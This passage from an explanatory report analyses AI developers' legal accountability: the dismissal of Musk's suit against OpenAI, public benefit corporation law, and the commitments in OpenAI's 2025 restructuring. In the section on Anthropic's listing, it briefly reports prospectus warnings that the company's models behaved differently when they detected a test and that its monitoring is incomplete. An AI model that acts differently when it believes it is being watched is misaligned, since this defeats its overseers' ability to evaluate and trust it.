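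On April 7, three weeks before the trial, Musk asked instead for all improper gains to go back to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to reverse the October 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and supervise OpenAI's future products and fundraising. When the trial opened, he was seeking $150 billion for the charity, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*.

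OpenAI objected that this was in substance a derivative claim, and that the judge had already ruled out such claims. It added that under section 5223 of the Corporations Code only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director. It also argued that a court could not practically supervise a company's business decisions indefinitely. The order Musk wanted would have required OpenAI to honour its original commitments, and a judge would have had to decide whether each new product met them.

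Even under Musk's revised remedies, the farmer would still have depended on the nonprofit's directors. The nonprofit would have had more money and perhaps different leaders, but the two terms Musk said he had attached were about OpenAI's legal form and the openness of its technology, not how much anyone in another country should receive.

### The trial and the verdict

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury began deliberating on May 18, 2026, and in less than two hours all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. The judge was hearing Musk's expert testify on remedies when the verdict was announced.

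The jury was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She adopted its verdict as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason.

Musk sued on August 5, 2024. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, so that claim was in time only if he neither discovered the breach nor should have discovered it before August 2021. He had two years to bring a claim for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff for that claim was August 2022.

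OpenAI had a good deal of evidence that Musk knew earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little. The judge's January order supports part of this, since she saw no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion.

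Anyone trying to enforce a mission that an organization abandons gradually would face the same difficulty he did. A donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but one who waits until the harm is obvious may miss the deadline to sue.

### What the court did and did not decide

The court decided that Musk brought these claims too late. It did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken the trust's terms, or whether OpenAI had departed from its mission. The last question is broader than whether OpenAI broke a promise to one donor.

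Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Musk before the trial on whether such donors can sue, and the verdict did not change that ruling. But she is a federal trial judge interpreting California law, so other courts can disagree with her, and OpenAI could challenge the ruling on appeal.

Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" in a post that The American Bazaar quoted. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the decision was substantive because Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. The verdict settled what Musk knew or should have known by the deadline, but not whether he had a good claim before then.

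Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still described this as a plan on May 21. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won on the deadline, he would normally still have to prove in further proceedings that the trust existed and was breached.

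### The arguments the jury did not reach

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity." OpenAI had moved all its employees and nearly all the intellectual property it had developed from the nonprofit to the for-profit company. Molo compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

Altman and OpenAI answered that they had never promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They said Musk knew this and had sued because he could not get control of OpenAI for himself. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came without conditions and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company also said it had spent the money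 "exactly as intended and in service of the mission".

The documents contain evidence for both sides. Altman's 2017 message expresses enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure at the time, but does not promise to keep it permanently. About three-quarters of Musk's money had arrived before he left the board, much of it before the assurances he relied on most. He had also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". That makes it harder to believe that independence from business was a condition of his gifts. Brockman's notes are strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders were not frank with Musk, but weaker evidence of a trust, because misleading a donor about future plans is different from accepting a gift on binding terms.

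OpenAI might be right about the nonprofit form and still be bound by its mission. A charity can own a business, and the law does not generally require it to do all its work through a nonprofit. But its directors must make sure that the arrangement serves the charitable purpose and that the charity gets fair value for what it transfers. Whether they have done so concerns the public more than it concerns Musk, and the two attorneys general are best placed to take that question to court.

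### Reliance on the attorneys general

Section 12598 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets. The attorney general can investigate, sue to recover assets and ask a court to remove directors. Section 12596 generally gives the attorney general ten years to bring such suits, whereas Musk had three. In Delaware, the attorney general can sue charities' directors for breach of duty. Section 284 of the state's General Corporation Law also lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers.

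These powers would be enough to stop a bad transaction or undo a diversion of assets, but much less useful for directing money to a particular place. If OpenAI's directors chose in good faith to spend everything on medical research in the United States, an attorney general would have trouble showing that this fell outside a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity.

Attorneys general also have few staff for this work. The court in *Holt* widened standing partly because it saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. In 2016 the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School counted about 355 full-time staff across all state charity offices, for a country with more than a million charities. OpenAI is prominent enough to get attention anyway, and its own filing says the two attorneys general spent more than a year reviewing its restructuring. But checking every year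 whether a large foundation is serving its purpose takes more staff time than reviewing one transaction, and attracts less publicity.

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. The two states together have about 40 million residents, roughly half of one percent of the humanity that OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in October 2025 that he would not oppose the restructuring, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. It is sensible for a California official to want that commitment, but it does not help people in other countries. An attorney general who pressed OpenAI to spend more abroad and less at home would be acting within the charity's purpose, but would have little to gain from it at the next election.

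Public officials still have an advantage as enforcers over donors like Musk, who was running a competitor and at one point wanted the charity's money for himself. An attorney general has no such stake. Attorney General Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit in 2025.

People without standing can still try to persuade the officials who have it. In January 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to examine whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. In April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits and other groups, including the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, the open letter Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. Twelve former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case.

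In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked to the two attorneys general. The petitions probably helped, though Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on the company. In October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring with conditions. The farmer could write to them too, but they would have no duty to act on her letter, and American courts generally will not review an attorney general's decision not to sue.

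## Does being a public benefit corporation oblige a company to serve anyone but its shareholders?

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must consider people other than shareholders, but only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. The company can also give up its PBC status if its board and enough of its shareholders agree. Anthropic and the OpenAI company that sells ChatGPT are both PBCs. Attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a charity, but no charity controls Anthropic.

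### The duty to balance

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The rules are in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of its General Corporation Law (sections 361 to 368). Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduced negative one, on at least one category of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The category can be small, so a company could meet this requirement by promising to support chamber music in one town.

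The directors' main duty, under Section 365(a), is to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and the stated public benefit. The statute doesn't weight these interests or set a minimum for any of them. Suppose a developer's directors are considering spending $500 million a year on a free version of its model for poor countries. They could approve the plan, reject it or pay for half of it, and defend any of these decisions as a balance.

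If the developer's customers drive down the price of the maize farmer's crop, she is arguably someone its conduct materially affects. If its certificate mentions humanity, she is also part of the public benefit. The directors would have to weigh her interests in either case, but they would owe her no duty under the public benefit provisions. Section 365(b) says those provisions do not give a director "any duty to any person" because of that person's interest in the benefit or in the company's conduct.

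Section 365(b) also protects directors from their shareholders. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they are well informed and disinterested (free of conflicts of interest), and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision. A founder with $10 billion of shares can vote to put profit first and still count as disinterested, unless the same holding would create a conflict in an ordinary company.

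### The first court decision

No court directly addressed these duties for 13 years, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued the first ruling on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends money to international students to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was short of cash and about to break the terms of its own loans. Two investment funds that had already lent it nearly $109 million offered more if they could convert the old debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in a 2021 financing round. Conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half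 the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

A group of shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued. They relied on *Revlon*, a 1986 decision requiring directors who sell control of a company to get the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests as well as price. He left open whether courts should still examine the sale of a PBC more closely than its everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing of interests fell outside a "range of reasonableness".

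He dismissed the case because the shareholders had not overcome section 365(b). They conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they had to allege that it had neglected to learn about all three of the interests it was meant to balance, but they complained only about its search for a better price. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they had to allege waste, meaning that MPower got essentially nothing in return, when in fact it had received badly needed cash.

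The shareholders later argued that the committee hadn't balanced anything. Cook rejected this because it was not in their complaint and they had no facts to support it, although they could have asked for the company's records. He did not find that any balancing had taken place. The directors won without having to show that they had thought about the students MPower was set up to help, or that the deal was good for those students. It may well have been, since it kept their lender in business.

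This was one trial judge's ruling on one complaint, and Delaware's Supreme Court could disagree, but corporate lawyers read it as strong protection for boards. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares section 365(b) to the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors' informed and honest decisions, and advises boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the protection can also defeat claims against the other side of a deal, in this case the two funds.

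### Who could sue a $1 trillion company

Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

In a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies, which is 0.0002% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 of shares each could bring a case together. Private companies don't have the $2 million alternative, so their threshold can be much higher. The table assumes that all of a company's shares are worth the same.

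| Company | Value of 2% | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, worth $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Listed, worth $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Private, worth $852 billion (OpenAI's valuation in May 2026) | About $17 billion | About $17 billion |

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. That stake would easily meet the threshold for suing, but an employee's few million dollars of shares would not. In an ordinary Delaware company, a shareholder suing on the company's behalf needs no minimum holding, as the online textbook Open Casebook explains.

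Suppose investors with $2 million of shares in the $1 trillion company object when its directors refuse to pay for the free version. To sue on the company's behalf, they must normally have owned shares when the board made the decision. They also need facts showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, did not inform themselves about the interests at stake, or approved something no sensible person would. If the directors read a report on the cost, the needs of poor countries and the company's stated purpose before voting no, the suit will almost certainly fail.

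The investors would have a better case if the minutes showed that the directors had discussed only the share price, but they still might not win much. Delaware companies can include a clause in their certificates that protects directors from paying damages for careless mistakes. Under section 365(c), that clause also protects directors who fail to balance, as long as they have no conflict of interest and the certificate doesn't provide otherwise. The investors could still ask for an injunction. A judge might order the board to reconsider the question properly, but the board could vote no again.

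The farmer can't bring even this claim, because she owns no shares. That is true whether the directors weighed her interests and decided against her or never considered her. If the developer's product injured her, she might have an ordinary negligence claim, which section 365(b) does not remove. But she can't sue over a lower maize price, or the lack of a free version, by arguing that the company failed to balance her interests against its shareholders'. As worded, section 367 also seems to exclude an attorney general, who owns no shares, whereas charity law makes the attorney general the main enforcer.

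An advocacy group might be able to get round this by buying $2 million of shares in a listed developer and keeping them in case it ever needed to sue. It would still own the shares, so the real cost would be modest for a large organization. But the group would face the same difficulties of proof, and the farmer would depend on it deciding to take up her cause.

### Reports that the board designs itself

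A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under section 366, the report must contain objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. A company can commit to publishing the report or to using an outside standard, but the statute requires neither.

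A developer could therefore choose wider access to AI as its objective, measure it by the number of users, and report success even if every new user lived in a rich country. The farmer has no right to see the report. Section 366 contains no penalty for a poor or missing report. Because a private company may send its report only to its shareholders, outsiders have trouble finding out whether PBCs comply or what they measure.

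How well a company can measure its public benefit also depends on its purpose. MPower can count the students it has financed. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that measurement is harder for an AI company. She said that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity", and that someone surrounded by that belief might not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit.

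### The freedom to refuse money

The best argument for the public benefit corporation is that it lets directors do things that shareholders might otherwise stop. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means of increasing shareholders' long-term value. This restricts directors much more when the company is for sale than in everyday decisions, when a board can usually argue that care or generosity will help the company's reputation.

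Suppose two buyers want an AI developer. One offers $100 billion and has a record of releasing models without testing them. The other offers $90 billion and would keep the existing safeguards. If an ordinary corporation's board had decided to sell control for cash, it would have to take the best price. After Cook's ruling, a PBC's board can lawfully choose the safer buyer, even though its shareholders would receive $10 billion less.

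Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk's offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. His example may overstate the pressure on an ordinary board. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let directors keep blocking a bid they sincerely believed was too low. PBC status therefore helps most when directors accept that the price is generous but object to the buyer for other reasons.

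But the PBC's directors could just as lawfully take the $100 billion. The statute removes an obstacle to protecting the public but doesn't require directors to do it. In most PBCs the shareholders elect the board, so shareholders who couldn't successfully sue over the lost $10 billion could still vote the directors out.

### Joining and leaving

Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public benefit corporation is "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond shareholders' gains. Its durability depends partly on how easily a company can give up that status.

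Under Delaware's original 2013 rules, an existing company could become a PBC only if holders of 90% of its shares approved, and a PBC needed two-thirds approval to give up the status. Shareholders who opposed becoming a PBC also had appraisal rights, meaning they could have a court value their shares and require the company to buy them out. In 2015 the state lowered the 90% threshold to two-thirds.

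In 2020 Delaware removed these special votes and appraisal rights. A company can now usually become a PBC, or stop being one, with the approval of its board and a majority of its voting shares. In a PBC with 1,000 voting shares, holders of 334 could once have blocked a change back to an ordinary corporation, but now 501 votes are enough to make the change if the board approves. The amendment also made it easier to become a PBC. Veeva Systems, a publicly traded software company, did so in 2021.

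Making it easy to give up PBC status puts the public at risk, because the shareholders who vote on the change would gain if the company stopped balancing their interests against those of others. The statute gives no vote to the people who benefit from the company's public purpose. A company can set stricter rules for itself, and Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing Anthropic's structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. But Anthropic chose these rules, and another PBC could do without them.

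xAI shows how quickly a developer can change its mind. It gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation within about a year of its founding, three months before Musk filed his federal lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. The public learned of the change only in 2025. xAI has since merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. None of this proves that xAI treated the public worse after dropping the status. But anyone who had relied on its legal form would have been wrong for a year without knowing it.

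### The developers' purpose clauses

xAI's stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment "taken as a whole", which would have allowed the company to harm some people if it helped others more. Anthropic could pursue its purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, in good faith without ever serving the farmer.

OpenAI Group shares the nonprofit's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. But directors of a public benefit corporation balance the public benefit against other interests, so their duty is only to take that mission into account. OpenAI Group's charter makes an exception for safety and security questions, on which directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This exception would not help the farmer with prices, free access or a share of the profits.

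All these purposes are so broad that a developer could cite almost any useful product as progress. A narrower purpose would be easier to check. If a developer's certificate named free agricultural advice for smallholders in low-income countries as a public benefit, its board would find it harder to justify a report that didn't mention smallholders. Those farmers still couldn't sue, but a shareholder with enough stock would have a specific complaint.

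### What a stock exchange listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said the company was set to become the most valuable PBC, and expected it to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it lost billions of dollars. There is little precedent for this. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were listed or planned to be soon. The listed ones that Ortutay named, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

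Listing made it much easier for Anthropic's investors to sue, because they now need to own only $2 million of shares rather than 2% of the company. It also brought in many new owners who may care mainly about the share price. Kreps said the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. When that happens at a listed company, investors can watch the share price fall.

The law professors who commented on Anthropic's filing mostly saw the PBC form as useful but incomplete. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, wrote that Anthropic's governance can protect its promise to be trustworthy but "cannot fulfill it alone". He thinks Anthropic sets rules for itself and explains its decisions well but is weaker at monitoring its own failures. He cited the filing's warnings that the company's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every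 use of them, and that the company may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These problems also affect the balancing duty, because directors can weigh only the harms they know about.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not make clear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. He had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The balancing duty falls on directors, so if executives make such a decision without taking it to the board, a shareholder may have no board vote or minutes to challenge, and would have to argue that the directors failed to supervise.

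Gadinis expects a listing to make much more information public, partly because securities law requires it and partly because companies want investors' trust. Outsiders know less about private companies. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola Law School, said of OpenAI that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to disclose much. But the disclosure rules for listed companies exist mainly to inform investors. If an outage led a large bank to stop using Anthropic, the company would probably have to include it in its reports. A decision not to offer Claude in the farmer's language might cost the company almost nothing, so the company could leave it out.

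## What did OpenAI's 2025 restructuring keep, drop and add?

OpenAI's charity still controls its business, but since October 2025 the business has no longer had to put the mission ahead of profit, except on safety and security issues. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made 20 commitments to them. None of the commitments specifies how much of its gains OpenAI must share, or with whom.

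### From the first plan to the final deal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Press reports valued the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculated to be between 9% and 19% of the company.

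Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was conducting his own. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the cap on investors' profits would still end. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office, dated October 27. The next day, Jennings announced a statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

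### Who owns and controls OpenAI Group

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's share has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation now owns 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

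The Foundation also has a warrant to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only if the share price is more than ten times higher when the warrant expires after 15 years. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so the shares that existed then would have to be worth more than $5 trillion in 2040. Above that, the Foundation would get more shares the higher the price rose, but OpenAI has not published how many.

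The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares called Class N, and does not depend on the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

At closing, shareholders would have struggled to win such a vote against the Foundation. With the Foundation's 26% against, about 90% of the other shares would have had to be in favor, which was impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacement for anyone the shareholders removed.

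Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), citing an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer, reported that dismissal now requires two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI Group had eight such directors in September 2026, so six would have to agree. The Foundation could replace directors who refused, but that would be much more drastic.

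OpenAI also dropped the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so OpenAI could in principle have built it and decided not to sell it. Microsoft now has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, through 2032, as Fortune reported when the deal closed.

### How the attorneys general can enforce the terms

The memorandum is an agreement between the California Attorney General's office and OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (California Attorney General, 2025). OpenAI Group is not a separate party. If OpenAI Group broke a term, California would most naturally bring its claim against the Foundation, which controls it.

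The agreement has no expiry date, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fines, and a breach would not automatically undo the restructuring. A judge would have to choose the remedy, probably an order that OpenAI keep its promises. Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If it hadn't, his office could argue that it was free to challenge the restructuring. He kept all his other legal powers over charities.

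The two parties can end the memorandum by written consent, without asking a court or the public. A future attorney general could therefore release OpenAI from it.

Delaware's terms are mostly the same. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings obtained them as a condition of not objecting. She told the press afterwards that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public's benefit. Her office described the attorney general as the legal representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". On this view, the attorney general already represents the maize farmer, although the farmer cannot instruct her.

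The table lists the main terms. Either attorney general could act on a breach of any of them, except the promise about headquarters, which only California obtained.

| Subject | What OpenAI must do | How long the term lasts | Who else could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Let only the Foundation appoint OpenAI Group's directors | While the Foundation holds Class N shares | The Foundation |
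| Mission | Give OpenAI Group the nonprofit's mission, and get the Foundation's approval to change it | Approval right lasts while the Foundation holds Class N shares | The Foundation |
| Safety decisions | Have OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission | No end date | The Foundation, as a shareholder |
| Safety committee | Let a Foundation committee require precautions or stop a release | No end date | The Foundation, under a contract with OpenAI Group |
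| Free services | Give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it | The Foundation, under a contract with OpenAI Group |
| Reporting | Publish a report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | No end date | Nobody |
| Headquarters | Keep both headquarters in California | While this is compatible with the mission and the directors' duties | Nobody |

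The terms on control depend on the Foundation keeping its Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board. The directors could sell the shares if they believed the money would do more for the mission than control would. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete, and California can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

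But an attorney general who received notice could stop the sale only by persuading a court that the directors were breaching their duties. Once the shares were sold, the Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and its right to approve changes to OpenAI Group's mission.

OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions". The requirement gives the Charter some legal backing again, now that the old operating agreement is gone. However, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise to stop competing with a safer rival is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company directly.

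### Terms on safety and security

The strongest terms concern safety and security, where OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. If a new model failed a safety test and delaying it for three months would cost $2 billion in sales, the directors would not be allowed to weigh the lost sales against the danger, though directors of an ordinary PBC could.

As a second check, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI Group must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

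It is hard for outsiders to tell how far these powers reach. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. The mission-only rule covers everything the committee does, but outsiders have no full list of what else counts as safety or security. The coalition regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, for example, where a company's interests could easily conflict with the public's.

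These terms support the narrowest reading of "benefit all of humanity", which is that AI should do no catastrophic harm. They protect the farmer as much as anyone else, even if she buys nothing.

### Terms on sharing the benefits

None of the 20 commitments sets an amount or a share of profits for OpenAI to give away, or specifies a price, a date or a region. The Foundation must carry out its charitable purpose, but it already had that duty. Its promise to spend $25 billion, which Taylor announced the day the deal closed, is not in the memorandum.

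The promise of free services comes closest. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to its models, research and employees, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for the mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation needs. The Foundation could therefore ask for free use of a model to give farmers advice in their own language, and OpenAI Group would have trouble refusing.

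Nothing obliges the Foundation to ask, though, and its purpose is so broad that an attorney general would have trouble making it do so.

Californians got somewhat more from the memorandum than the rest of humanity did. It opens with OpenAI's plans to create jobs, expand its offices and generate tax revenue in California. These passages are mostly background and not binding promises, but the term on headquarters is binding.

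### Whether the mission and the business advance together

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first plan but still "inherently contrary" to its charitable mission. The first plan would have removed nearly all of the attorneys general's power over the business. They can now question how the nonprofit's directors use their control, including a failure to remove company directors who undermine the mission. The coalition thought the regular meetings and reports might produce more supervision in practice than before 2025, when the attorneys general had wider powers but no fixed routine for using them.

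The coalition's main complaint was that the mission no longer outranked profit in every decision and the nonprofit no longer managed the business directly. It also doubted that a 26% stake and a warrant were worth as much as the nonprofit's old stake and its claim to profits above the cap.

OpenAI answers that its mission and its commercial success advance together. Taylor said that the more the company succeeds, the more the nonprofit's shares will be worth, so the nonprofit can spend more on philanthropy. This is a good argument when a decision helps both the company and the public, as selling a better medical model might.

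The Foundation's 26% stake does less for the public when the public's interests conflict with shareholders'. Suppose OpenAI Group could add $10 billion to its value by ending a free service that is worth $5 billion to people in poor countries. The Foundation would gain $2.6 billion and other shareholders $7.4 billion. Even if the Foundation spent its whole gain on the people who had lost the service, those people would still be $2.4 billion worse off. The directors could approve the change anyway, because PBC law lets them balance these interests and the rule that they consider only the mission does not cover prices.

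OpenAI's argument could also weaken the safety rule. A director who believes that commercial success serves the mission might defend an early release by arguing that the revenue will pay for safety research and charitable grants. The rule forbids considering shareholders' gains, but a court would find it hard to separate those gains from the mission if directors sincerely believed that one served the other.

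The warrant creates a similar worry. Not For Private Gain argued that it gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. OpenAI describes the warrant as depending on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation gains nothing from a quick rise that doesn't last, but it still gains if OpenAI Group becomes enormously valuable.

In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked the two attorneys general to reject the plan. It argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit only formally in control. If that is right, the control that the attorneys general preserved is largely illusory. The claim is difficult to test because nearly the same people run both organizations, so the nonprofit would seldom need to overrule the company publicly even if its control were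 real.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the deal closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the overlap to advance the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 it added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

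The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

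The memorandum's wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", could mean that someone already on both boards should have left OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI brought in a newcomer instead. Delaware's version requires only that two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepted that the appointment met the minimum, though it said the appointment fell short of the intent.

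After Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. As Foundation directors they owe duties to humanity, but as OpenAI Group directors they must balance shareholders' interests. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference, which OpenAI Group's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to remove OpenAI Group's entire board, those nine would be voting on their own seats. Kolter and Christiano, the other two directors, would need to persuade four of them to reach a majority of six.

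Six directors also have commercial links to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince lead companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board can easily meet the requirement if it does not treat business ties as disqualifying.

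Christiano is plausibly an independent board member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### How the Foundation has used its powers

Kolter testified in Musk's trial in May 2026 that the safety committee had formally used its power to delay model releases twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is some evidence against Public Citizen's view, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, why, or whether it did so before or after the restructuring.

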